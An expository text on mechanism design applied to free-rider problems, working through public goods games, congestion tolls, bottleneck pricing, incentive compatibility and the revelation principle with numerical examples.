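# Mechanism Design and Free Riding: Changing Payoffs so that Cooperation Is Incentive-Compatible

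## Free riding and why a change in payoffs might cure it

Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others produce without contributing to it, or making others worse off without compensating them. A household protected by a levee that only its neighbours paid for is free riding. So is a driver who joins a crowded road and makes everyone behind a little later. Free riding can leave a whole group worse off than it needs to be, even when all its members understand the problem.

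Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of such situations. A mechanism is a rule that turns what people report or do into a collective decision and a payment for each person. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* traces the theory to Leonid Hurwicz's work in 1960. Economists already accepted that taxes might have to pay for some shared goods. The new theory let them work out which rules do best under which conditions. The proposed cure for free riding is to change what people pay and receive so that cooperating is each person's best choice.

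### When the problem arises

David Hume described the difficulty in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can see that the project collapses if he fails to do his part. A thousand people could hardly manage it, since each would look for a pretext to leave the work to the rest. Garrett Cullity (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, gives three conditions under which members of a group may have this incentive to hold back:

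- the benefit each member receives depends mainly on how much the others contribute;
- contributing is likely to cost a member more than the contribution brings back to that same member;
- one member's decision has little effect on how much the others contribute.

A member in this position can reason, "If the others produce the good, I get it for nothing. If they do not, my contribution will not bring it about. So I do better by keeping my money." When many people reason this way, the group may produce the good inefficiently or not at all. (An outcome is efficient when it gives the largest total of benefits minus costs for everyone combined.) Cullity points out that a group can have a free-rider problem without any actual free riders, since nobody can enjoy a good for nothing if the group never produces it.

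People can contribute either by giving up resources to make something that would not otherwise exist or by restraining themselves to limit a harm they cause together. Cullity's examples are volunteering for military service and limiting pollution, respectively. Paying for a levee is also a contribution of the first kind, and driving less is one of the second.

The levee is a public good because one household's safety takes nothing from another's, and the builders cannot readily exclude anyone who lives behind it. The rush-hour trip has an external cost, meaning the part of its cost that falls on people other than the driver. Hindriks and Myles, in the textbook chapter *Public Goods*, call a road an impure public good once it becomes congested, since each further user then reduces the benefit to the rest. A toll gate can also keep people off it. Traffic is still a free-rider problem, though.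 Cullity argues that such problems can arise even over private goods, such as tax-funded health care, provided that people think they can receive the good without having helped to produce it. Drivers who stay at home produce a faster road, and those who still drive get to use it.

### Four people with twenty tokens

The standard model for both cases is the linear public goods game. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, an experiment with 182 men at a German university, used a common version. Four people receive 20 tokens each, and each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every contributed token pays 0.4 to each member, the contributor included. If person *i* contributes *x*ᵢ tokens, that person ends with

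20 − *x*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄).

A player who contributes one token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The other three players gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, so the group gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each ends with the original 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the contributors end with 24 each. Compared with full contribution, the free rider gains 12 and the other three lose 8 each, or 24 in total.

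Keeping the tokens is a dominant choice here, meaning it is best whatever the others do. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* states the general condition for a group of *N* members in which a contributed token pays each member β. Contributing nothing is dominant when β is below 1, and contributing everything is best for the group when *N*β is above 1. These conditions concern monetary payoffs, not how people in laboratories actually play.

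The same arithmetic covers restraint. Let a kept token stand for a rush-hour trip taken, and a contributed token for a trip given up. If person *i* takes *y*ᵢ trips, so that *y*ᵢ = 20 − *x*ᵢ, the formula becomes

32 + 0.6*y*ᵢ − 0.4 × (the trips of the other three).

Each trip brings its driver a net gain of 0.6 and costs each of the others 0.4, an external cost of 1.2. Nothing has changed except the starting point. In the levee version we begin with no levee and count what contributions add; in the traffic version we begin with an empty road and count what trips take away. (On a real road some trips are well worth their external cost, so the efficient amount of traffic is seldom zero.)

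The game is a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma: holding back is dominant, although everyone would prefer that all cooperate. Holding back is not dominant in every free-rider problem. Cullity gives the example of policing. I may prefer not to pay for a police force that millions of people already support, though it may be worth my while to join a local patrol if there is no police force at all. The large force still has trouble finding willing contributors.

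### Making contribution pay

Cullity sorts the possible cures by whether they alter the actions open to people, the outcomes of those actions, or people's preferences. Fencing a common pasture removes an action. Fines, taxes and tolls alter outcomes. Moral education, and norms that make people ashamed to free ride, alter preferences, though neighbours' disapproval can also be a penalty in itself. Repeating the game leaves the payoffs of each round unchanged, but a player who expects to meet the same people again may cooperate to keep their goodwill. Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, pastures and other shared resources found groups that governed themselves by such means, without state regulation or private ownership, when members could communicate, watch one another and build reputations. Those conditions are easier to meet in a small group with a shared identity than among the drivers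 of a large city, most of whom will never knowingly meet. Changing the payoffs appeals in large, anonymous groups because it doesn't depend on goodwill or on people remembering how others behaved.

Suppose an authority taxes each kept token at a rate *t* and divides what a person pays equally among the other three. Keeping a token now yields 1 − *t*, and contributing it still yields 0.4, so contributing is better when *t* is above 0.6. The player also receives a share of the tax that others pay, but this share depends only on their choices, so it doesn't change which option is better for the player. The table shows one player's final holding before the tax and with a tax of 0.7, when each player contributes either everything or nothing.

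| Others who contribute | No tax: contribute | No tax: keep | Tax of 0.7: contribute | Tax of 0.7: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 | 32 | 30 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 28.67 | 26.67 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 | 25.33 | 23.33 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 22 | 20 |

In every row, keeping the tokens is better by 12 without the tax, and contributing is better by 2 with it. Everybody therefore contributes and ends with 32, and nobody pays any tax. The money has to go to the *other* members for this rate to work. If the authority divided it among all four, each payer would get a quarter back, and the rate would have to exceed 0.8 to have the same effect.

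### What the authority would have to know

Such an easy cure requires an authority that can see who contributes and can make people pay. Money in a pot is easy to count, and a camera can record a car, but effort on a joint project is much harder to observe. Enforcement also uses resources that a group of willing contributors would save. Cullity describes penalties as exchanging one free-rider problem for a more tolerable one.

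The authority must also know what the good is worth, which is the harder requirement. If the experimenter multiplies the pot by 0.8 instead of 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.2 to each member, and the group loses 0.2 on every token. A tax above 0.8 still makes contributing dominant, so all four players contribute all their tokens to a project that should not have gone ahead, and they end with 16 each instead of the 20 they could have kept.

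Paul Samuelson gave the test for how much of a public good is worth having in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). One more loaf of bread can feed only one household, so an efficient supply of bread makes each buyer's benefit from a further loaf equal to the cost of baking it. One more metre of levee protects every household at once, so the benefits have to be added up. Samuelson's rule says that the efficient amount of a public good, *G*, is the amount at which the summed marginal benefits equal the marginal cost:

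MB₁(*G*) + MB₂(*G*) + … + MBₙ(*G*) = MC(*G*).

"Marginal" here means "of one more unit". Below that amount, another unit adds more to people's benefits than to the cost, and above it, another unit adds less.

Take five households behind a levee that costs 100 per metre of height, and suppose that they value each successive metre as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
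| First metre | 60 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 150 |
| Second metre | 50 | 35 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 110 |
| Third metre | 30 | 22 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 70 |

The efficient height is two metres, since a third would cost 100 but bring benefits of only 70. No household values even the first metre at 100, so none would build it alone.

A majority vote does not reliably lead to this height either. If the five households share the cost equally, each pays 20 per metre. A, B and C vote for the first metre, but only A and B vote for the second, so the levee ends up a metre too low. Hindriks and Myles show that in votes like this one, where each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, nobody gains by voting insincerely. But the outcome follows the median voter, here household C, and does not depend on how strongly A and B want the extra metre. It is efficient only if the median voter's marginal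 benefit equals the average.

### False signals

Samuelson's 1954 paper explained why the obvious remedy, asking people what the levee is worth to them, yields answers one should not trust. As quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), it held that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals", pretending to want a collective good less than he or she really does.

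Suppose the town builds the levee's second metre if the reported benefits add up to at least its cost of 100, and divides that cost in proportion to the reports. If everyone is honest, the reports total 110, and household A, which values the metre at 50, pays about 45. If A reports 40 instead, the total is exactly 100, the town still builds, and A pays 40. But if all five households understate their benefits by a fifth, the total falls to 88 and the town doesn't build the metre, even though it was worth more to them than it cost.

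Charging everyone 20 whatever they report does not help. A and B gain from the second metre at that price, and they can report a million without paying more. C, D and E would pay more than the metre is worth to them, so they do best to report zero. The fixed charge removes the reason to understate that people have when their payment rises with their report, but it leaves them free to exaggerate in whichever direction suits them.

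A shopper who pretends not to want bread at the going price goes home without any, so she loses by lying. Samuelson saw that collective goods lack this check. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, reprint a passage in which he imagines a community trained to report its preferences by rule, and objects that any one person could still "snatch some selfish benefit" by breaking the rule. In a sequel published a year after that passage, *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, Samuelson wrote of the "fatal inability" of any decentralized market or voting mechanism to reach the optimum. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, interprets Samuelson as holding that a best outcome exists and that someone with enough knowledge could identify it, but as offering no workable way to find it.

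A person can therefore free ride in action, by keeping the tokens, taking the trip or dodging the bill. A person can also free ride in reports, by misstating what they want so that the decision or the bill comes out in their favour. The tax on kept tokens deals only with action. A town could collect every levee bill in full and still build to the wrong height, because the bills were based on false reports. A road camera can record that a car passed at half past eight, but not whether the driver was about to miss a flight or had nothing much to do. The authority lacks this private information about a person's preferences, which economists call the person's type.

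For some years many economists took Samuelson's verdict as a reason not to look for a solution. Tideman and Plassmann credit Edward Clarke with the 1971 idea that overturned it, which was to charge each person the cost that their choice imposes on everyone else. Reporting honestly then becomes each person's best option. A toll that charges drivers for the delay they cause applies the same principle to an action rather than a report. Some of Samuelson's pessimism is still justified under narrower conditions. *The Theory of Incentive Mechanisms and the Samuelson Critique* concludes that, when the group is large and the designer may use only rules that do not depend on what people believe about one another, decentralized arrangements can deliver efficient outcomes for private goods but not for public ones.

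## Tolls that charge drivers for the delay they cause

A toll is easiest to design when the planner already has the information that Samuelson thought people would hide. We assume for now that a road authority knows how much each road slows down as cars join it. It also knows drivers' value of time, the amount they would pay to save an hour, which is the same for everyone. Each driver is too small a part of the traffic to noticeably affect the delays or the toll.

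Suppose *x* drivers use a road and each takes *c*(*x*) hours, so that together they spend *x* × *c*(*x*) hours. One more driver spends *c*(*x*) hours on the trip and lengthens everyone else's trip by *c*′(*x*), the slope of the delay curve. The total therefore rises by

*c*(*x*) + *x* × *c*′(*x*).

The new driver bears *c*(*x*) in person. The other drivers bear *x* × *c*′(*x*), which is the external cost of the trip.

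If a trip takes 10 + *x*/100 minutes when *x* cars are on the road, each trip takes 20 minutes when there are 1,000 cars. Another car adds a hundredth of a minute to each trip, too little for anyone to notice, but this adds up to 10 minutes across the 1,000 cars. The additional trip therefore takes 30 minutes of people's time, but its driver has reason to count only 20. If an hour is worth $12, a $2 toll charges the driver for the other 10 minutes.

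The Pigouvian toll, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is this external cost measured at the efficient level of traffic. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) formally defines the toll on each road in a network as the road's flow times the rate at which its delay rises with flow, both measured at the flow that minimizes total travel time. When drivers then choose the routes that minimize their own travel time plus tolls, they produce that flow.

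The result concerns a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no one gains by departing alone. When drivers care only about time, every route in use between the same two places must take equally long, or some of them would switch. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001), Roughgarden and Tardos describe the efficient pattern as the equilibrium that would arise if each driver counted *x* × *c*′(*x*) as well as his or her own delay. The toll makes drivers count it. (The result requires that total delay, *x* × *c*(*x*), rise at a steady or increasing rate as traffic grows.)

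### Pigou's two roads

Everyone in a suburb must drive to the city by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide road. So everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour driving.

With a share *x* of drivers on the narrow road, the average time in hours is *x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1, or 1 − *x* + *x*². This is smallest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take an hour, for an average of 0.75 hours. The narrow road's delay curve has a slope of 1, so at this split each driver on it causes the others ½ × 1, or half an hour, of total delay. A toll worth half an hour brings the narrow road's total to ½ + ½ = 1 hour, the same as the wide road, so nobody gains by switching.

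The table shows what happens at other tolls, with everything in hours per driver, averaged over both roads.

| Toll on the narrow road | Share using it | Travel time | Toll revenue | Time plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A toll of half the right size still brings three quarters of the possible saving. But a planner who measured the delay each driver causes others on the crowded, untolled road would get a full hour, and a toll that high would empty the narrow road and eliminate the saving. A toll that changes with traffic and always equals the current *x* × *c*′(*x*) can avoid this. Travel time plus toll on the narrow road is then 2*x*, and drivers stop joining it when *x* reaches one half.

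Pigou's own version of the road example, from 1920, used carts and gave no numbers. McDonald traces its history in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (2013). Pigou used the roads to argue, wrongly, that any competitive industry with diminishing returns produces too much, not to illustrate external costs. Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the crowded road would choose to charge the efficient toll. Pigou dropped the example from later editions, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s.

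Knight's point holds in the table, where the toll that raises the most revenue, 0.5, also gives the lowest travel time. But this depends on drivers having a free alternative that never gets crowded.

### How bad untolled traffic can be

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. For the two roads it is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it is at most 4/3 in a network with any number of roads if the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic, *c*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*.

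Their proof begins by halving the equilibrium traffic on every route. The halved traffic takes at least a quarter of the original total time, since there are half as many cars and the delay on each road is at least half what it was. One more car on a road now adds 2*a*(*x*/2) + *b* = *ax* + *b* to total time, which is the delay drivers faced on that road at the full equilibrium. Every route in use had the same delay at equilibrium, so rearranging the halved traffic would not save time. Restoring the other cars adds at least that delay per car, or half the original total time. Any way of routing all the traffic therefore takes at least ¼ + ½ = ¾ of the equilibrium time.

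The limit no longer holds when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, it stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows abruptly. Without a toll, everyone still uses it and spends an hour. At the optimum, about 79% of drivers use it and get through in five and a half minutes, while the rest take the wide road. The average falls to about 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5, and it grows without bound as the exponent rises. The toll that achieves this optimum is worth about 55 minutes, ten times the remaining delay on the narrow road.

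These are worst cases. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimated upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the price of anarchy in Singapore. It also gives general conditions under which the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. The ratio takes the number of trips as fixed, so it excludes any waste from trips that were not worth making.

### Who gains before the revenue comes back

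The last column of the two-roads table is 1 in every row. With the efficient toll, drivers on the wide road still spend an hour, and drivers on the narrow road save half an hour but pay a toll they dislike just as much as the delay, so nobody is better off yet. The authority holds the entire gain of 0.25 hours per driver as toll revenue. If it divides the revenue equally among all drivers, whichever road they took, everyone's cost falls to 0.75. Spending the revenue on something drivers value as highly would benefit them equally.

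*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) reports an earlier result that, on any network with straight-line delays, such tolls do not lower drivers' total cost when the tolls are counted as a cost, and can raise it. In the two-road example, if only half as many people commute, they all take the narrow road, spend half an hour, and are already travelling efficiently. A toll of *x* × *c*′(*x*) would charge each of them the equivalent of another half hour without changing the traffic.

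### The choice not to travel

Drivers can usually also stay at home. Suppose there is one road, and the value people place on a trip is spread evenly from 0 to 1. When a share *x* of them travel, congestion costs each traveller *x*. People travel if the trip is worth more to them than it costs, so the least keen traveller values it at 1 − *x*. Without a toll, people join until 1 − *x* = *x*, and half of them travel. An extra trip also delays the other travellers, which costs them *x* in total, so its full cost is 2*x*. The efficient share therefore satisfies 1 − *x* = 2*x*, and one third travel. The toll equals the external cost at that share, which is also one third.

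| | No toll | Toll of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share travelling | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Congestion cost per trip | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Congestion cost plus toll | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Travellers' total gain from their trips | 1/8 | 1/18 |
| Toll revenue | 0 | 1/9 |
| Total gain | 1/8 | 1/6 |

The total gain rises by a third, but everyone who used to drive is worse off before the toll revenue is returned. Those who keep driving pay 1/6 more per trip, and those who stop driving lose a trip that was worth making at the old cost.

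An equal refund to the whole population gives each person 1/9. People who keep driving still lose 1/18 each, because the toll leaves them 1/6 worse off before the refund, while those who never drove gain 1/9. If the refund goes only to people who drove before the toll, each receives 2/9 and all of them gain. The authority would then need a record of who used to drive and a way to prevent people from earning a refund by driving more.

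Differences in the value of time complicate this further. In the simulations of *Evaluating congestion pricing schemes using agent-based passenger and freight microsimulation* (2023), a charge for driving within an area left about 59% of people worse off and about 40% better off. The changes ranged from a loss of $6.90 per weekday to a gain of $10.10. Equal refunds made the outcome fairer but did not guarantee that everyone gained. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021) proposes refunds that would benefit every driver, whatever their wealth or value of time.

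Knight's private owner does less well here. With no good free alternative to the road, the toll that raises the most revenue is one half, and only a quarter of people travel, fewer than the efficient third.

In *City Tolls*, Arnott (2005) draws the standard diagram behind this example, with curves for demand, the cost a driver bears and the full cost of a trip. He warns that the net gain may be only a modest fraction of the revenue. In the table, the gain is 1/24 and the revenue is 1/9, so spending three eighths of the revenue on collection would cancel the gain.

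The principle extends to more complicated choices. In *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026) let people differ in how much they value several destinations, with staying at home as one possible choice. They show that prices based on the same marginal costs still make the efficient pattern an equilibrium.

### A toll in place of a queue

The discussion so far has ignored when people drive, but in William Vickrey's 1969 bottleneck model, drivers choose only when to travel. The version here follows *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025). Suppose 6,000 cars must cross a bridge that lets 3,000 through per hour, and all the drivers want to cross at nine. Each hour early costs a driver $10, each hour late costs $40, and each hour in the queue costs $20. Small (2015), in *The Bottleneck Model*, gives these proportions as the usual approximation to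 the evidence.

The cars need two hours to cross, whatever anyone does. In equilibrium every driver must bear the same total cost, or some would change their timing. The drivers at the two ends of the rush meet no queue, so their bad timing must cost the same. If the rush starts *a* hours before nine and ends *b* hours after it, then 10*a* = 40*b* and *a* + *b* = 2. This gives *a* = 1.6 and *b* = 0.4, so the rush lasts from 7:24 to 9:24. The driver who crosses at 7:24 bears 1.6 × $10 = $16, and so does everyone else in some mixture of waiting and bad timing. In general, with *N* cars, capacity *s*, earliness cost β and lateness cost γ, the cost per trip is

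βγ/(β + γ) × *N*/*s*.

| Crosses at | Cost of bad timing | Wait without a toll | Cost of waiting | Toll that replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:24 | $16 | none | $0 | $0 |
| 8:12 | $8 | 24 minutes | $8 | $8 |
| 9:00 | $0 | 48 minutes | $16 | $16 |
| 9:12 | $8 | 24 minutes | $8 | $8 |
| 9:24 | $16 | none | $0 | $0 |

The queue forms because drivers set out unevenly. From 7:24 to 8:12 they reach the bridge at 6,000 an hour, twice what it can carry, and after that at only 1,000 an hour. The total cost is 6,000 × $16 = $96,000, half of it from waiting. Small points out that the total would be the same if drivers valued their time differently. If an hour of waiting cost $40 instead of $20, each minute in the queue would cost twice as much, but the queue would be half as long.

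Suppose the authority replaces the cost of waiting with an equal toll. The toll starts at zero at 7:24, rises by $10 an hour to a peak of $16 at nine, and falls by $40 an hour to zero at 9:24. Drivers can then reach the bridge at a steady 3,000 an hour and cross without waiting, each at the same minute as before. Crossing earlier or later than nine still costs them $48,000 in total, because the bridge cannot carry everyone at nine, but the $48,000 of waiting has become toll revenue. Drivers are exactly as well off as they were in the queue until the authority returns that money, which it could not do with the time they lost waiting. A refund of $8 to each driver lowers the cost of a trip from $16 to $8.

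The toll also gives the right incentive to people who can choose to stay at home. One more car adds $16 to the total cost of bad timing, and each driver bears $16 in bad timing and toll combined. The toll is still necessary once traffic flows freely, because the queue would return without it.

The time a driver waits at a bottleneck is a poor guide to the delay they cause others. Vickrey's *Principles of Efficient Congestion Pricing* gives the example of a car that passes a choke point at 7:10 after waiting only five minutes. If the queue lasts until ten, this trip makes it one car longer from 7:10 until then, which adds 2.83 vehicle-hours of delay. Vickrey (1993) therefore insisted that a toll must cover the effect on people who travel later.

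Drivers may gain even before any refund if the queue blocks traffic. Small describes models in which a long queue lowers the capacity of the road behind it. Suppose the queue cuts the bridge's capacity to 2,500 an hour throughout the rush. Without a toll, the rush then lasts 2.4 hours and each trip costs $19.20. A toll that prevents the queue restores the original capacity and lowers the cost to $16, including the toll. Small also cites simulations in which drivers varied and only one of two parallel bottlenecks was tolled. Most drivers in them gained without receiving any of the revenue.

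The exact halving of costs depends on everyone wanting to cross at the same time. In *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026) assume that preferred times are evenly spread, as Vickrey originally did, and find that the best time-varying toll can save proportionally much more.

Jalota and colleagues also examine how well simpler tolls work. If all 6,000 drivers must cross, a flat toll doesn't reduce queueing, because drivers pay the same whenever they cross. An earlier result they cite shows that a toll with a single well-chosen step removes half the queueing, which would save $24,000 in this example. A flat toll does much better when travellers can take public transport instead. In simulations based on San Francisco's Bay Bridge and New York City, flat tolls set to maximize revenue left total costs at most 8–25% above the minimum, though the gap widened when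 public transport was a much poorer option.

### What the planner must know

To set these tolls, a planner needs to know:

- **How delay responds to traffic.** The slope matters as well as the delay, and it matters at the efficient level of traffic, which nobody may yet have seen.
- **How many people would travel at each price, and when.** A toll that moves with traffic needs less of this knowledge if delay depends only on the cars now on the road. At a bottleneck it also depends on who will arrive later.
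- **What time is worth in money.** This includes the cost of being early or late. Each driver knows these values better than the planner does, and may have reason to misstate them.
- **What else people can do.** A toll may push traffic onto a free road that is already crowded. Arnott adds that income tax already discourages work, and a toll on commuting could make that worse.
- **Whether drivers really are small.** An airline or a delivery fleet delays its own vehicles as well as other people's. In models with a finite number of drivers, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, note that equilibria can remain far from efficient even under the best tolls of a given type.
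- **What it costs to collect the toll.** The planner has to compare this with the gain in efficiency, which may be much smaller than the revenue.

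## What it means for cooperation to be incentive-compatible

A road authority that does not know how much drivers value an hour of their time can ask them, but they may have as much reason to give a false answer as the households behind the levee had.

Suppose a bridge costs 100 and only two people would use it. It is worth 80 to Ann and 60 to Ben. The town again builds the bridge if the stated values add up to at least the cost, and divides the cost in proportion to those values. The table shows each person's gain, which is what the bridge is worth to them minus their bill.

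| Ann states | Ben states | Does the town build? | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | Yes | 22.9 | 17.1 |
| 40 | 60 | Yes | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | Yes | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | No | 0 | 0 |

Each person gains by lying if the other is honest. If both lie, the values they report add up to only 60, so the bridge isn't built, even though it was worth 40 more to them than it would have cost.

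### The parts of a mechanism

The town's procedure has the same parts as every other mechanism with payments. Each person *i* has a type θᵢ, which the planner cannot see, and sends a report *r*ᵢ. A decision rule *d* turns the list of reports into a decision. A payment rule *p*ᵢ turns the same list into a bill for person *i*. Here Ann's type is 80, the decision is whether to build, and her bill if the town builds is 100 × *r*₁/(*r*₁ + *r*₂).

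Reports can also be votes, bids or orders. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) credits Leonid Hurwicz with defining a mechanism as a system of communication. People send messages, and a rule they know in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Economists call the mechanism direct if the messages are statements of type, as in the bridge example.

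Most of the theory assumes that utility is linear in money:

utility of person *i* = *v*ᵢ(*d*, θᵢ) − *p*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is what the decision is worth to that person. A bill of 10 then hurts Ann equally whether or not she gets the bridge, and she would give up 80 for the bridge however much she has already paid for other things. This is plausible for small bills and less so for bills that take a large part of someone's income. The assumption lets the planner separate the decision from the question of who pays. Moving 10 from Ann's bill to Ben's leaves their total utility unchanged, so building is efficient whenever the bridge is worth at least 100 to the two of them together.

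### What people know about one another

The town can remove Ann's reason to lie by making her price independent of what she states. For example, it could build the bridge only if both figures are at least 50, and then charge each person 50. Ann's figure would then affect only whether she gets the bridge at that price, and she wants it exactly when it is worth more than 50 to her. She can therefore state her true value without knowing or guessing anything about Ben.

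This mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive-compatible. Writing *r*₋ᵢ for everyone else's reports, the condition is

*v*ᵢ(*d*(θᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − *p*ᵢ(θᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*d*(*r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ)

for every person, every true type θᵢ, every alternative report *r*ᵢ and every set of reports from the others. The left side is what a person gets by being honest, and the right side is what the same person gets by reporting something else.

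The condition does not guarantee a good decision. If the bridge were worth 95 to Ann and 45 to Ben, the total would still be 140, but Ben would honestly state 45 and the town would not build. A rule under which the town never builds and never charges anyone also satisfies the condition.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is less demanding. Each side of the inequality becomes an average over the others' possible types, assuming they report honestly. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two possible values equally likely.

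Suppose a mediator has a buyer and seller trade whenever the buyer reports the higher value, at a price halfway between the two reports. A seller who has a value of $0 and reports it honestly will sell for $10 or $50, an average of $30. If the seller claims a value of $80 instead, the $10 sale is lost but the $50 sale becomes a $90 sale. Counting the lost sale as $0, the average rises to $45, so the seller does better by lying.

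The mediator can fix this by making some trades uncertain. If the reports are $0 and $20, the two trade at $20 with probability 5/6, and if they are $80 and $100, they trade at $80 with the same probability. If the reports are $0 and $100, they still trade at $50. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 from either report and so gains nothing by lying, although the pair sometimes miss a trade that would have helped both. But honesty is not a dominant strategy. A $0 seller who learned that the buyer had reported $100 would get $50 by being honest and an average of $66.67 by lying, so the mediator has to keep the reports secret.

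The averages also depend on beliefs. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, note that the planner and all participants would ordinarily have to know what each person believes about the others. They suggest that a planner might achieve this by publishing past frequencies. They also prove that for honesty to be best under all possible beliefs, it must be a dominant strategy.

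Implementation in Nash equilibrium suits people who know each other's types, as neighbours might, when the planner does not. The planner chooses the messages and outcomes so that, whatever the types are, at least one Nash equilibrium exists and every Nash equilibrium gives an outcome the planner wanted. If the planner just asks each person for their own type, honesty is an equilibrium for every combination of types only if it is a dominant strategy. This is because any reports the others could send would be honest for some combination of types, so honesty must be a best reply to all of them. To make use of what people know about one another, the planner must use other messages, as in the Nash mechanisms that economists later devised for public goods.

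### The revelation principle

A planner could invent any number of ballots, auctions and forms. The revelation principle lets us study them all through direct mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any mechanism and an equilibrium of it. In that equilibrium, a person of type θᵢ sends some message *m*ᵢ(θᵢ).
2. Now add a clerk. The clerk asks each person for their type, works out the message that someone of that type would have sent, and enters it under the old rules.
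3. If everyone is honest with the clerk, the clerk enters the same messages as before, so the decision and the bills are the same.
4. If Ann gives a false type, the clerk enters the message meant for that type. She could have sent this message herself under the old rules, and it would not have made her better off. So lying to the clerk does not make her better off either.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy if the old messages were dominant strategies, and best on average if they were best on average. Allan Gibbard published the first version of this result in 1973, and several economists, including Dasgupta and colleagues, independently extended it to the Bayesian case.

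The clerk in effect misreports on people's behalf. Suppose that, under some set of rules, people state half of what a bridge is worth to them. If Ann and Ben honestly report 80 and 60, the clerk halves both figures and gets a total of 70, so the town still does not build. The principle is most useful for proving that a goal is impossible, because if no direct mechanism with honest reporting can reach it, no mechanism can.

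The proof requires each person's message to depend only on that person's type. When people know each other's types, Ann's message may depend on Ben's type too. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) points out that honesty may then not be an equilibrium. By lying, Ann could change the message the clerk enters for Ben as well as her own.

The principle also does not show that a direct mechanism is practical. A driver's type might include the value of every departure time on every route, which is more than most people would want to report. Myerson's version assumes a trustworthy mediator who hears each person in confidence, but real planners may not be trustworthy or keep the reports private. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes direct mechanisms as a tool for analysis. Researchers find the best one and then look for a more realistic mechanism with the same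 result.

The proof also does not rule out other equilibria. It shows that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest, but the clerk's new mechanism may have dishonest equilibria that the old one did not.

### When honesty is an equilibrium and things still go wrong

Three neighbours vote on whether to raise a levee by one metre or two. All three want two metres but vote for one. Nobody can gain by switching, since the other two votes would still decide the outcome. Honest voting is a dominant strategy, but only weakly, because a dishonest vote makes no difference unless the other two voters disagree. Dasgupta and colleagues use a vote like this to show that a rule can work well if people play their dominant strategies and badly if they play some other Nash equilibrium.

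They also construct a case in which dominant strategies lead to a bad outcome. Each of two people has a false report that serves them as well as the truth, whatever the other does. If both make their false reports, the outcome could be improved for one of them without hurting the other. This can happen only when people are indifferent between some of the outcomes. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that people may reasonably choose the truth when they lose nothing by it. That is a claim about behaviour, and experimenters have since tested whether people even notice that honesty is best.

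A mechanism can have both a good and a bad equilibrium. Suppose that Ann and Ben know each other's values under the proportional bill for the bridge. If Ann states 60 and Ben states 40, the town builds the bridge, each pays the figure they stated, and together they gain 40. Neither wants to change, because a lower figure would stop the bridge from being built and a higher one would raise that person's bill. But 40 and 20, the last row of the table, is also an equilibrium, in which the bridge isn't built and they gain nothing. To get it built by acting alone, Ann would have to raise her figure to 80 or Ben his to 60, and whoever did so would pay all that the bridge is worth to them.

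Novikov gives a similar example from the workplace, in which the members of a team all receive the agreed pay if their joint output reaches a target and nothing if it falls short. Everyone working is an equilibrium, and nobody working can be one too.

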